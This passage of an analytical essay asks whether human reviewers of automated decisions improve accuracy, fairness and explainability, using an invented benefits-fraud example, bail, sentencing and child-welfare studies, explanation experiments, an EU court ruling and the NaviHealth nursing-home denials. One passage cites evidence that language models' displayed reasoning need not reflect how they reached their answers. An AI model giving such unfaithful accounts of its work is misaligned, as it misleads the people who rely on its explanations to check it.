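Better software nevertheless changes what a caseworker's overrides achieve. Suppose a new version flags the same 160 fraudsters but only 10 innocent people. The careful caseworker still clears 80 per cent of the false flags and 5 per cent of the true ones, which means eight innocent people and eight fraudsters. By the office's count, he corrects eight mistakes and makes eight new ones. The hasty caseworker clears two innocent people and eight fraudsters, so the office would make fewer mistakes without him.

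The careful caseworker is as valuable to the innocent people as before, because he saves eight of the ten from losing their income. A manager who looks only at overall accuracy will conclude that he is useless. Whether the office should keep him depends on how bad it is to miss a fraudster compared with cutting off an honest claimant.

The reviewer may also become less careful. Three in four of the flags he saw used to be false, but now only one in 17 is. There is little direct evidence on how reviewers cope with such rare errors. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises the possibility that radiologists unconsciously change their threshold when software gives them a batch with more cancers than usual. A caseworker whose flags are nearly all true might likewise become quicker to confirm them. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 30 per cent of the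 later suggestions were wrong, and in the Nottingham test set the tool was wrong in 28 of 60 cases, so we can learn little from either about a reviewer who meets one error a week.

The remaining errors are probably also harder to spot. If the new version has learned to recognise ordinary family loans, the innocent people it still flags will tend to be those whose files do look like fraud. Rereading the files won't help much, so the caseworker would have to get new information, most likely from the claimants.

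With 170 flagged people instead of 650, the same staff could spend almost four times as long on each case and phone each person. But an office that bought the software to save money may prefer to cut staff.

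## Does human review make results more just?

A caseworker who clears eight out of ten wrongly flagged people has a good accuracy record, but he may still be unjust to the other two. They may have told him the same story as someone he believed, or they may both have foreign surnames.

Justice also requires considering the particulars of each case (individual justice) and treating like cases alike, and error counts measure neither. Software that applies one formula to everyone already treats like cases alike, though crudely, so people usually want a human reviewer for individual justice. But a reviewer needs discretion to make exceptions, and he can use it to grant one claimant an exception and refuse it to another with a similar case.

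### Two claimants with the same flag

Suppose the neighbour also receives benefits, her deposits also doubled for two months, and the software gives both women the same score. One caseworker clears the claimant, and another confirms the flag on the neighbour.

If the neighbour was hiding wages, both caseworkers were right, and the cases looked alike only because the software had no field for the difference. But the neighbour's sister may have lent her money too, and the colleague may never have phoned to ask. In that case, she lost her income because of which caseworker got her file. If he did phone but disbelieved her because of her accent, the office discriminated against her. Whichever of these happened, the records show two identical scores and one override, so nobody can tell from them whether the reviewers achieved individual justice or prevented it.

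If both women are honest, confirming both flags would have been consistent, but the claimant would have lost her income and the neighbour would have been no better off. The neighbour's real complaint is that the office could have found out about her loan, as it did for somebody else.

Reviewers do differ in this way in practice. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of a child abuse hotline that uses a risk score, finds that senior workers are far more likely to send a report for investigation, even after allowing for the score and other case details. Whether a family is investigated therefore depends partly on which worker handles the call. This is unfair to families who get a stricter worker, though the study found no evidence that the effect of experience varied with the child's race.

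### Can only a person judge an individual case?

Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve individual justice. He defines individual justice strictly, as requiring an official to assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it to previous cases or generalising from them. His conclusion is hard to avoid on that definition, because software trained on past claimants can only compare a new claimant with them, and more details about her only make the comparison finer.

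The definition also shows the conflict with equal treatment. A caseworker who does not compare the claimant with anyone else cannot ensure that he treats her neighbour the same way.

Huq doubts that humans judge people purely as individuals, because even good judgement often rests on sound generalisations. If a caseworker believes the claimant because people who volunteer their bank statements are usually honest, the caseworker is also judging her by what other people did. An office also doesn't have to give individual evidence to humans and statistics to machines. It could feed the sister's message to the software and show the caseworker only a score.

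Huq then makes a narrower version of the argument, using an example adapted from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screen is blue 90% of the time. Its owner, who is out, can reasonably believe that it is blue now. A friend who walks past and sees a blue screen has a different kind of evidence, because she would have noticed if it were another colour, whereas the owner would still have believed it was blue. Huq thinks statistics are good enough for predictions, such as whether a defendant will appear in court. He accepts that the friend's kind of evidence has a special role when an official has to establish what somebody did in order to hold them responsible.

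A fraud flag is an accusation about the past, so it matters to the claimant whether the evidence would be different if she were innocent. The software would have flagged her whether the extra money came from her sister or from an employer, since either would have doubled her deposits. A record of the transfer from her sister's account is better evidence, because it would look different if an employer had paid her.

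Huq still denies that this gives her a right to a human decision. He thinks the special value of such evidence lies mostly in deterrence, which is the state's concern, not hers. This seems to overlook that someone accused of fraud has her own reason to object to evidence that would look the same if she were innocent. But her objection is to the evidence, and an office could meet it by using software to request the transfer record.

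The best reply to Huq concedes that people generalise when they judge. A good caseworker relies on generalisations too, but he can notice when one doesn't fit the person in front of him, for a reason nobody listed in advance. In *The Death of the Legal Subject*, Geddes (2022) draws a similar contrast between algorithms, whose authority comes from facts about populations, and a legal tradition that tries to approximate the actual individual through careful evaluation. This reply supports human review only when the caseworker looks for generalisations that don't fit. If he only reads the score, he also relies on facts about populations, and applies them less consistently than the software does.

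An exception made for one person can also help others. If the caseworker writes down that he cleared the claimant because a family loan isn't income, his colleague can apply the same reason to the neighbour, and over time the office develops a better rule. Huq mentions a similar benefit: human decisions can develop legal rules case by case, while a retrained system may classify people differently without giving anyone new guidance. He adds that institutions could develop rules by other means. If the caseworker overrides the system without recording a reason, the exception helps only the claimant.

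### Kentucky: leniency for some

In June 2011 a new Kentucky law recommended that judges release defendants without money bail if a risk tool rated them low or moderate risk. Judges could still demand money, and a defendant who cannot pay stays in jail. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a man who could not raise $7,500 in 2018 and spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, analysed 142,089 bail decisions from before and after the law. The tool had not changed, and high-risk defendants, for whom the law recommended nothing, served as a comparison group. Among low- and moderate-risk defendants, the recommendation raised the share released without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Judges had treated the two groups much the same at these risk levels before the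 law, so their discretion created a racial gap between people with identical scores.

Most of the gap came from differences between judges. When Albright let the response to the law vary by judge, the racial difference shrank by three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant. Judges who saw more Black defendants followed the recommendation less. For every ten-point increase in the Black share of a judge's defendants, the response was about four points weaker. A Black defendant was therefore at a disadvantage mainly because of where the police had arrested her, and she might have found nothing wrong if she compared herself with white defendants before the same judge.

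These racial results come from a working paper. A revised version, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025), keeps the finding that recommendations change judges' behaviour, but its outline has no section on race.

### Virginia: mercy for the young

Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing nonviolent offenders in the early 2000s. If the score was low enough, the state's guidelines recommended an alternative to jail or prison, but judges made the final decision. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compares offenders who just qualified for the recommendation with those who just missed it. Those who qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison. However, judges gave an alternative to fewer than half of the people recommended for one.

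The score rated young defendants as higher risk, because youth is one of the best predictors of reoffending. After its introduction, defendants under 23 became 4 percentage points more likely to be locked up, relative to older defendants. In the researchers' simulation, the increase would have been 15 points if judges had always followed the tool. Judges evidently thought that young defendants deserved some leniency for their age, despite their higher risk of reoffending. This is a success for human discretion, although a legislature that wanted the same result could have left age out of the score.

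Across the state, Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the tool changed racial disparities, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a rise of about 12 per cent in Black defendants' sentences relative to white defendants'. Among the half of judges who seemed to respond most to the score, Black defendants' sentences rose by about 17 per cent relative to white defendants', partly because Black defendants had higher scores. Judges were also more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores. Stevenson and Doleac call the result a red flag but hesitate to generalise from it, since judges who rely on a tool may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

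A newer study of more than 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions in Virginia also found a racial pattern in the overrides. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* reports that judges sentenced Black and white offenders about equally harshly based on risk scores alone. But when the tool recommended an alternative to jail, judges rejected it disproportionately often for Black offenders, who served about a month longer on average than similar white offenders.

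The lead researcher, Yi-Jen Ho, argues that following the tool would also reduce crime. About 14 per cent of offenders reoffended when the judge accepted a recommended alternative, compared with about 26 per cent when the judge chose jail instead. But judges may have jailed people because they saw a danger that the tool had missed, so those figures don't prove that the overrides were mistakes.

### Allegheny County: a narrower gap

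The best evidence in favour of reviewers comes from the child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, where workers caught some of the faulty scores in the study by De-Arteaga and colleagues. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) analysed four years of the workers' decisions and interviewed workers about how they used the risk score. If the tool had decided alone, the share of cases sent for investigation would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. The workers' decisions reduced the difference to 9 points.

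The interviews suggest that workers reduced the disparity by looking at the whole situation and making allowances for what they took to be the tool's limits. In an example from GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), an account by one of the researchers, a worker checked a parent's criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse and considered a prison term from ten years earlier irrelevant to the current situation at home. If the police and courts have treated Black people more harshly in the past, ignoring old records will help Black families more, even if the worker never thinks about race. GroupLens likewise credits the workers with reducing the disparity whether or not they meant to.

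A smaller gap doesn't prove that more decisions were right. Workers could have narrowed it by sparing Black families needless investigations, by overlooking Black children in danger, or by investigating more white families. An investigation intrudes on parents but may rescue an abused child. The comparison is also with decisions made by the tool alone, so it doesn't show how families would have fared if the county had never bought it.

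### When advice fits a stereotype

Field studies rarely show why a reviewer accepted one output and rejected another. In experiments, researchers can vary the person described and keep the advice the same. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested for *selective adherence*, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype about the person's group. They found this tendency among 904 participants in the Netherlands, and it made no significant difference whether an algorithm or a human expert had given the advice.

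Selective adherence is worse for the people it affects than a general habit of following the software. If the office's caseworkers confirmed every flag, the neighbour would face only the software's biases. If they confirm flags on people they already distrust and question the rest, they add their own biases to the software's, and the office can still cite many overrides as evidence that review works.

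The pattern did not appear when the researchers repeated the experiment with 1,345 Dutch civil servants. The repeat took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm and wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. The researchers suspect that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, that is encouraging, but nobody knows how long such alertness lasts.

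In *The impact of human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether reviewers would correct a discriminatory AI system. About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. Some used a system that discriminated, and others used one programmed to be fair. Participants were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Decisions made with the fair system showed less gender bias, though participants' own biases still influenced their choices. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the system.

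The participants could hardly have corrected the discrimination by studying one candidate at a time, because a recommendation to reject a particular woman can look reasonable until someone compares it with the recommendations for similar men. Reviewers may also share the biases built into the system. AlgoSoc's *Interactive workshop* (2025) describes a session in which experts discussed two real systems, one from health care and one from welfare, and observed that developers had built both on the biased intuitions of the people who were supposed to check them. A workshop discussion is weak evidence about how common this is, but the problem is easy to imagine in an office where experienced fraud investigators chose the system's warning signs.

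### Why the findings differ

Three of the field studies estimate what would have happened if everyone had followed the tool, which makes their results easier to compare. The first two rows of the table give the size of a gap, and the Virginia rows give the change in a group's chance of incarceration after the tool was introduced, compared with white or older defendants.

| Study and group | If everyone had followed the tool | With human discretion |
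|---|---|---|
| Albright: Black defendants in Kentucky | 3.3 points less likely to avoid money bail | 9.3 points less likely |
| Cheng and colleagues: Black children in Allegheny County | 20 points more likely to face an investigation | 9 points more likely |
| Stevenson and Doleac: Black defendants in Virginia | Up 3.7 points, though the estimate is fragile | No detectable change |
| Stevenson and Doleac: defendants under 23 in Virginia | Up 15 points | Up 4 points |

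The racial gaps in Kentucky and Allegheny ended up about the same size, but Kentucky's judges had widened the gap while Allegheny's workers had narrowed it. The tools' recommendations partly explain the difference. Kentucky's law recommended leniency for 90 per cent of defendants, so a judge who overrode the recommendation usually denied the defendant leniency. Allegheny's tool was harsher on Black families, so overrides had more room to help them.

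The reviewers also had different information. The hotline workers had the call and the family's records, so they could ask what an old conviction had to do with the present report. Kentucky's judges decided within minutes and, according to McKay, saw only whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. A judge who knows little about the defendant and departs from the recommendation has to rely on general impressions, including impressions of the kind of people who come before the court.

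A mistake also has different consequences for each of them. McKay points out that a bail judge's errors are visible only when he releases someone who then commits a crime, because nobody can identify the detained defendants who would have behaved. Kentucky elects its judges, and Albright thinks the recommendation protected them by letting them share the blame with the legislature. Albright also thinks judges in racially mixed counties may have felt less protected. The data are consistent with that explanation but don't prove it.

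Virginia's sentencing of sex offenders lends some support to the idea of political cover. The state gave judges a second tool, which could recommend longer sentences for high-risk sex offenders but never shorter ones, yet sentences fell by about 24 per cent. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that a low score made judges feel safer about being lenient, as several judges had told them.

The hotline workers might investigate families with low scores because they fear missing an abused child, and in Allegheny those families were more often white. If so, some of the narrowing of the racial gap there came from extra investigations of white families, which would not have helped the Black families the tool had flagged.

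Finally, it matters whether anyone monitors the reviewers. Kentucky judges had to give a reason when they departed from the recommendation, according to Kentucky Law Journal's *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?*. But The Intercept (2020) reports that nobody oversaw how they used the scores and that they faced no penalty for ignoring them. Each reason can sound sensible even when the pattern across a hundred counties is unfair. To detect that unfairness, somebody has to check who gets the overrides. Counting them wouldn't have been enough, because people override for many reasons. *Overriding (In)justice* (Riley, 2024) traces pretrial officers' overrides to personal, professional and organisational pressures. And simply pushing staff to override less would have sent more young Virginians to prison and more Black families in Allegheny into investigations.

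### If the software treats your group worse

In this invented example, the benefits office serves two districts with 1,000 honest claimants each. In the claimant's district, relatives often lend each other money, so the software wrongly flags 100 people there and 50 in the other district. Caseworkers clear 60 per cent of the false flags in her district and 80 per cent in the other.

| | Claimant's district | Other district |
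|---|---|---|
| Honest people the software flags | 100 | 50 |
| Honest people still flagged after review | 40 | 10 |

Review by caseworkers has cut an honest person's risk of losing her payments in the claimant's district from 10 to 4 per cent, so the claimant has good reason to want it. The difference between the districts has also fallen, from 50 people to 30. But an honest person in her district is now four times as likely to lose her payments as one in the other district, up from twice as likely before, so she also has good reason to complain about the review.

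When the software's result favors her, she is better off if a reviewer can't override it. A Black defendant in Kentucky with a moderate score would have done better if the recommendation had bound the judge. A person the software has flagged can't know beforehand whether her reviewer will be like the workers in Allegheny or will readily believe the flag. She can improve her chances a little by giving him specific information that the score leaves out, such as the record of her sister's transfer, because then he needn't rely on what he thinks of people like her.

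But she can't discover the pattern from her own case. A letter that confirms her flag looks the same whether the caseworker was careful or prejudiced, and Albright needed years of court data to see what Kentucky's judges were doing. A successful appeal also doesn't help the rest of her district, because the software will go on flagging family loans.

Huq would therefore rather have the office correct the software for everyone than review people one by one. He tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" in place of a right to a human decision. At a minimum, the system would have to avoid flawed training data and meet common industry standards. This would address the cause of the errors in the claimant's district, but the standard might be too low. If every supplier's software mistakes family loans for wages, the office's system could meet industry standards and still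 flag her.

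## Does a human reviewer make the analysis easier to understand?

The claimant can't complain that the office's software wrongly counts family loans as wages until she finds out that it does. In its letter, the office told her only that it had stopped her payments. A human reviewer seems useful here because a person can give reasons, answer questions and sign the letter.

The claimant may want to know how the software arrived at the flag, why the caseworker confirmed it, or what would have changed the result. The caseworker is well placed to answer only the second question.

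### What the caseworker can tell her

Some software applies a simple rule, such as flagging any claimant whose deposits double while she declares no income. The caseworker can explain that rule in a sentence, but the office could print the same sentence in its letter without him. Other software learns from thousands of past claims and combines hundreds of details into a score. The caseworker probably sees only the score, so he can repeat that it was high or guess why. If the deposits are the one odd thing in the claimant's file, he will guess that they raised the score. If it really rose because she had moved house twice, his guess will be reasonable but wrong, and she will expect a letter from her sister explaining the deposits to prevent another flag next year.

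Only the caseworker can say why he confirmed the flag. "I saw the deposits and found no mention of a loan" is a good answer, because she then knows what to send him. But if he confirmed it because the software is usually right, and says so, she still doesn't know why the software raised the flag, and he can't explain that.

Her question about what would have changed the result has two answers. Smaller deposits would have kept the software from flagging her, and a record of the transfer might have persuaded the caseworker to clear the flag. The office can check the first answer by changing the deposits in her file and running the program again, but the caseworker can only predict what he would have done, and people often get such predictions wrong.

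His name gives her someone to phone, which is worth having even if he can't explain the score.

### Are people easier to understand than machines?

Huq doubts that human decisions are more transparent than automated ones. He discounts companies' secrecy about their software, since companies also use contracts to stop employees from sharing what they know. The better argument against automated systems is that nobody writes out the rules a trained system follows, so reading its code reveals little about how it will behave. Huq replies that engineers can choose a model that is easier to interpret, keep tamper-evident records of what it did, or change one input at a time to see whether the result changes. His reply is more convincing for a fraud score than for a large language model, whose inner workings researchers only partly understand.

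Huq points out that no generally accepted theory explains how thinking arises in the brain, and that people often cannot explain how they reached a conclusion. He suggests that humans and machines are about equally opaque in ordinary cases, so a wish for understandable decisions can't justify a right to have a human make them.

Huq concedes that we can question people about their decisions afterwards. They may not answer sincerely, but courts have rules for dealing with that. This difference was clearer when he wrote in 2020 than it is now, because people can also question a language model about its output. But *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites evidence that the reasoning such models display need not reflect the computation behind their answers. A caseworker can also invent a reason after the fact, though a court can cross-examine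 him and his employer can discipline him.

Huq compares a human decision with a machine decision, but the claimant has to deal with both. If the caseworker's decision is as hard to understand as the software's, adding the caseworker gives the claimant two obscure decisions to work out instead of one.

### Explanations that persuade the reviewer

The office could have the software give the caseworker an explanation for each flag, which he could pass on to the claimant. He might also use the explanations to catch mistakes, but experiments give some reason to doubt that they would help him catch more.

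Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 American adults hard factual questions along with answers from an imaginary chatbot. When an answer was wrong and came without sources, participants agreed with it 78 per cent of the time if it had no explanation and 83 per cent if it had one. Explanations also raised agreement with correct answers, from 67 to 78 per cent. They made people more trusting in general, and no better at telling good answers from bad ones. (Agreement with wrong answers was high throughout partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.)

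The explanations also satisfied people's curiosity, reducing the share who would have asked a follow-up question after a wrong answer from 65 to 28 per cent. This matters to the claimant because a caseworker who doesn't ask a follow-up question won't make the phone call that would have cleared her.

Links to sources worked better, reducing agreement with wrong answers from 78 to 68 per cent when there was no explanation, although 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. Participants also agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself. This suggests that the benefits office should show the caseworker the bank records as well as a paragraph about them.

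Palod and his co-authors tested whether arguing both sides helps. They showed school-leavers difficult science and mathematics problems with a model's answers, half of which were wrong, and asked whether each answer was correct. The table shows three of the five groups, each of 25 people.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 60% | 54% |
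| The answer and arguments for it | 74% | 58% |
| The answer and arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |

Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the difference between 54 and 58 per cent is about four judgements. The results are also more mixed than the paper's summary, which says that one-sided explanations create false trust. The paper defines false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. On that measure, people who saw no explanation did worst, at 47 per cent, compared with 44 per cent for those who saw arguments in favour and 41 per cent for those who saw both sides. Arguing both sides did best on both measures, which makes it worth trying in a benefits office. The software would have to list reasons to think the claimant was honest, and the caseworker could check those too.

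People may not read an explanation critically if they already agree with its conclusion. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) inserted omissions, contradictions and invented details into a model's reasoning about moral scenarios and showed it to 800 participants. Participants often trusted the reasoning when they agreed with the outcome, regardless of its flaws, and they scrutinised it less when its tone was confident. A caseworker who already suspects the claimant may read the software's reasons in the same way.

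In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), explanations had no significant effect on how much of the software's advice participants accepted. But eye tracking showed that participants looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were deciding on. The researchers think the explanation reassured people and replaced their own checking.

An accurate explanation wouldn't necessarily solve this. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) points out that an explanation can faithfully describe how a model reached a wrong output without ensuring that the user will reject that output. If the software accurately reports that it flagged the claimant because of her deposits, the caseworker understands the flag but still doesn't know about her sister.

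### A right to an explanation, for ten euros a month

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she could not afford it. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her equal weight, and gave her a score that showed very good credit. An Austrian court found this explanation insufficient in 2019, but the agency did not add to it and the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling.

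The woman went back to court, and the case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). The court had already held in the SCHUFA case that a credit score can itself be an automated decision, but Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* notes that the judgment did not settle how much the person may learn about it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the court held that she has a right to an explanation of how the system works and of the result it reached about her. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied clearly enough for her to understand which of her data it used, even if the system is complicated.

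An expert appointed by the Viennese court had wanted the agency to disclose its mathematical formula. The CJEU held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough, because the woman the agency had assessed could not readily understand either. It suggested that the agency might instead tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the agency claims that some of the information is a trade secret, it must give that information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much she may see. Austrian law had generally refused access in such cases, and the CJEU ruled that a blanket refusal is incompatible with the GDPR.

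The court reasoned that people cannot effectively give their side or challenge an automated decision unless they understand the reasons for it. For example, a claimant who learns that smaller deposits would have prevented the flag knows to write about the deposits.

But the court was interpreting a right that applies to solely automated decisions, so the judgment may not help the claimant if the caseworker's review counts as meaningful. She could argue that the GDPR's phrase "at least in those cases" allows the right to an explanation to apply in other cases too, but the court did not decide whether it does. Adding a caseworker who cannot explain the software may therefore take away her right to have the office explain it.

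### Three ways to put the caseworker in the loop

How much anyone can explain also depends on when the software consults the human. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* classifies set-ups using a concept from theoretical computer science, the *oracle machine*, which is a program that can pause, send a question to an outside source called an oracle, and continue with the answer. In the paper's model, the human is the oracle, and the program has no access to how the human reached the answer.

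The paper counts only *real queries*, meaning questions whose answers affect which results are still possible. In the table, *x* is the claimant's file, *g* is the software's calculation and *f* gives the caseworker's answers. The formulas simplify the paper's definitions.

| Set-up | Result | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring: no real queries | *g(x)*, unless the human halts the process | The software decides to stop the payments, and the caseworker can only let this happen or halt it |
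| Endpoint action: one real query, at the end | *f(g(x))* | The software offers several outcomes, such as stopping the payments, reducing them or asking for documents, and the caseworker picks one |
| Involved interaction: several real queries, possibly without a fixed limit | Depends on *f(q₁)*, *f(q₂)* and so on, where each question can depend on earlier answers | The software asks whether a relative sent the money, then whether the claimant has to repay it, and continues from there |

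"Trivial" is a harsh word for the power to halt the process. Halting produces no result in the model, but it could save the claimant's income and let her pay her rent. The paper accepts that stopping a system can be a crucial safety role. Still, a caseworker who can only halt the process learns nothing about how the software reached its conclusion, so he has little to tell her.

In an involved interaction, each question the software asks shows what it is working on. The paper describes this as replacing one big black box with several smaller ones. If the software asked whether the claimant had to repay the money, the caseworker would know that loans matter, and a record of the exchange would let the claimant see where the analysis went wrong.

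The paper argues that there is an unavoidable trade-off between explaining a result and assigning responsibility for it. If the caseworker makes a single choice at the end, it is fairly easy to say what he contributed. After twenty exchanges, it may be impossible to tell whether the payments stopped because of his fourth answer, the software's use of his ninth, or both together.

"Unavoidable" seems too strong. The office could rerun the case with the fourth answer changed and see whether the result changes. This would often help, but it would not always settle the matter, since a different fourth answer might lead to different later questions. The trade-off also matters less to the claimant than to the caseworker, who may get the blame. The claimant can hold the office responsible whichever part of it made the mistake.

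More questions don't guarantee more influence either. The software could ask the caseworker things it could easily work out itself, or ask good questions and ignore the answers. A fixed list of twenty yes-or-no questions also involves him less than it seems to, because answering it is equivalent to making one choice from about a million (2²⁰) options. According to the paper, showing that a human is present is easy, but verifying how much the system asks of him is much harder.

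### Humanwashing

The phrase "human in the loop" can reassure people without giving them any information, because it is easy to show that a human is present. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare this to greenwashing, in which companies make their products sound better for the environment than they are. They define humanwashing as using language about human involvement to present a system as favourably as possible while leaving out its awkward features.

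The metaphor of a human "in the loop" may be partly to blame for confusion about the reviewer's role. In a remotely controlled machine, sensors send information to an operator, who sends instructions back. In everyday speech, keeping a colleague "in the loop" means sending her information that she normally needn't act on. An office could describe its caseworker as in the loop because he gets a copy of every decision, and the claimant might reasonably imagine that he controls the decisions.

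Wilson and colleagues argue that deployed decision systems usually have no loop in the engineering sense, because the decision doesn't return to the source of the information. This point matters less than the one about vagueness. If the office wrote "subject to human oversight" instead, the claimant would know no more.

The paper suggests asking what effect the human has and what evidence supports the claim. It considers the description probably humanwashing if the human has no evident effect on decisions. That may be unfair to an office whose reviewers do good work that nobody has measured, though such an office shouldn't advertise the work as a safeguard until it has checked. The argument is conceptual, and the paper doesn't count how often the label misleads people. It proposes surveys and workplace observation to find out what reviewers actually do.

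### What an honest letter would say

Wilson and colleagues want researchers to ask who is involved, where they are positioned, what they can see, when they can intervene and whether this has any meaningful effect. A letter to the claimant could answer the same questions. Most offices would prefer to write "a member of our team has reviewed your case", which can be true even if the caseworker spent only two seconds on it.

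A more honest version might read:

> Our software flagged your claim because your bank deposits doubled in March and April and you had declared no income. The software cannot tell a loan from wages. A caseworker looked at the flag and your bank records before we stopped your payments. He could have cleared the flag, but he found no explanation for the deposits and did not contact you. Proof that the money was a loan would probably have changed his decision. You can send it to him at the number below. Last year our caseworkers cleared 15 per cent of flags. When we rechecked a sample of the flags they had confirmed, four in ten were wrong.

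The letter and its figures are invented, but it answers all three of the claimant's questions without overstating what the caseworker can explain. If the software were too complex for the letter's first sentence to be accurate, the office would have to tell her so, or test which changes to her file would have removed the flag and report those.

The office has some legitimate objections. Fraudsters could use precise information about the flags to avoid them, so the office could keep exact thresholds out of the letter and show them to a regulator, much as the CJEU requires for trade secrets. A caseworker may not want his full name on a letter that takes away someone's income, so the letter could give a direct number and a staff reference instead. Neither objection justifies leaving out what the caseworker saw, what he could have done and whether he spoke to her. If the office had to state in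 hundreds of letters a month that the caseworker had not contacted the recipient, it might start phoning people first.

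## When does review become a formality, and who is then protected?

A caseworker who wants to phone people needs the time to do it. Suppose he works a seven-hour day, or 420 minutes, and has 70 flagged files to finish. Confirming a flag takes him two minutes. Clearing one takes 30, because he has to reach the claimant, get a document from her and write down his reason. If he confirmed every flag, he would need 140 minutes. Each clearance costs him 28 minutes more than a confirmation, so the other 280 minutes are enough for ten:

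(420 − 70 × 2) ÷ (30 − 2) = 10

In the earlier example of 10,000 claimants, about three-quarters of the flagged people were innocent. At that rate, about 53 of his 70 would be innocent, and even if he knew which of them to phone, he could clear only 19 per cent of them. The "hasty" caseworker in the earlier example cleared 20 per cent, so that caseworker may also have been short of time.

Managers can make this worse by expecting caseworkers to agree with the software 95 per cent of the time. Our caseworker can then clear only three people a day, whatever he finds. He may also have to defend each clearance to a supervisor, while nobody asks why he confirmed a flag. If he clears someone who turns out to be a fraudster, the file shows that he made the decision. An honest claimant whose flag he confirms will probably never appeal, and if she does, he can say he followed the software.

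A caseworker in this position may agree with the software even when he privately thinks it is wrong. That is different from automation bias, and training him to be more sceptical would not help much.

### Nursing-home stays in the United States

In June 2019, Frances Walter, who was 85 and allergic to pain medicine, was in a Wisconsin nursing home with a shattered shoulder. She had a Medicare Advantage plan, a privately run version of America's public health insurance for older people. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, had hired NaviHealth to manage such stays. NaviHealth's software, nH Predict, estimated that she would be ready to leave after 16.6 days. On the 17th day the insurer stopped paying, although she still could not dress herself or use the toilet without help.

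Casey Ross and Bob Herman told her story in a 2023 series for the health news outlet STAT, reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist*. A doctor had reviewed her case. Two days before the denial, one of NaviHealth's medical directors cited the 16.6-day estimate and claimed she had recovered enough to lose her coverage. More than a year later, a federal judge called the decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her thousands of dollars. By then she had spent her life savings on her care.

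The software compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with those of earlier patients in a database of 6 million. Its estimate of how long the patient will need care resembles an average, so some people will need longer. NaviHealth's case managers could ask for more days, and a medical director decided whether to end payment.

UnitedHealth Group, the largest American health insurer, bought NaviHealth in May 2020, after Walter's case. According to internal documents that STAT obtained, the company's target for case managers in 2022 was to keep their patients' combined stays within 3 per cent of the days the software predicted, and in 2023 it narrowed the margin to 1 per cent. Under the 2023 target, if the software predicted a total of 100 days for ten patients, they could stay for 101. If one of them caught pneumonia and needed five extra days, the other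 nine stays had to be four days shorter in total. Some patients did go home early or return to hospital, which gave the case manager a little room, but otherwise she could extend one patient's stay only by shortening another's.

Former employees described other pressures. One case manager had 27 patients, and 40 in a busy week. Managers questioned staff who repeatedly asked for extensions and suggested they might need retraining. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said NaviHealth fired her for missing her goals, including the one for length of stay, and for late paperwork, which she blamed on her caseload. If a nurse thought a patient was unsafe to leave, a training document told staff to say that the prediction came from similar patients and to ask why this one would be any different. NaviHealth said the document was meant to draw out evidence for a longer stay.

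The case managers, who knew the patients, worked under a target. When they did ask for more time, medical directors sometimes overruled them, even for patients still on intravenous antibiotics. After staff complained about one of these doctors, a supervisor said the doctor "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". The doctor with the power to decide may therefore not have read what the case managers wrote.

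These accounts come from a handful of former employees, most of them anonymous, so they do not show how often this happened. The company told STAT that the target was one of several measures, that it used company-wide data and that supervisors did not apply it to individual patients. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) states that only doctors refuse coverage, after considering each patient individually and "without relying on nH Predict". It counts about 2,000 care coordinators, who may approve care but not refuse it, and about 122 medical directors. It also says that coordinators use the software to help set review dates but remain responsible for the schedule.

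The timing of reviews matters even if every doctor ignores the estimate. Suppose each review has a one-in-ten chance of wrongly ending a patient's coverage. If the mistakes are independent, a patient who faces three reviews before she is well has a 27 per cent risk (1 − 0.9³), compared with 10 per cent for a patient who faces one. Gloria Bent, whose husband was recovering from brain surgery, won two appeals against NaviHealth's denials and lost a third a few days later. He went home with a fever, returned to hospital the next day and spent three weeks there recovering from meningitis.

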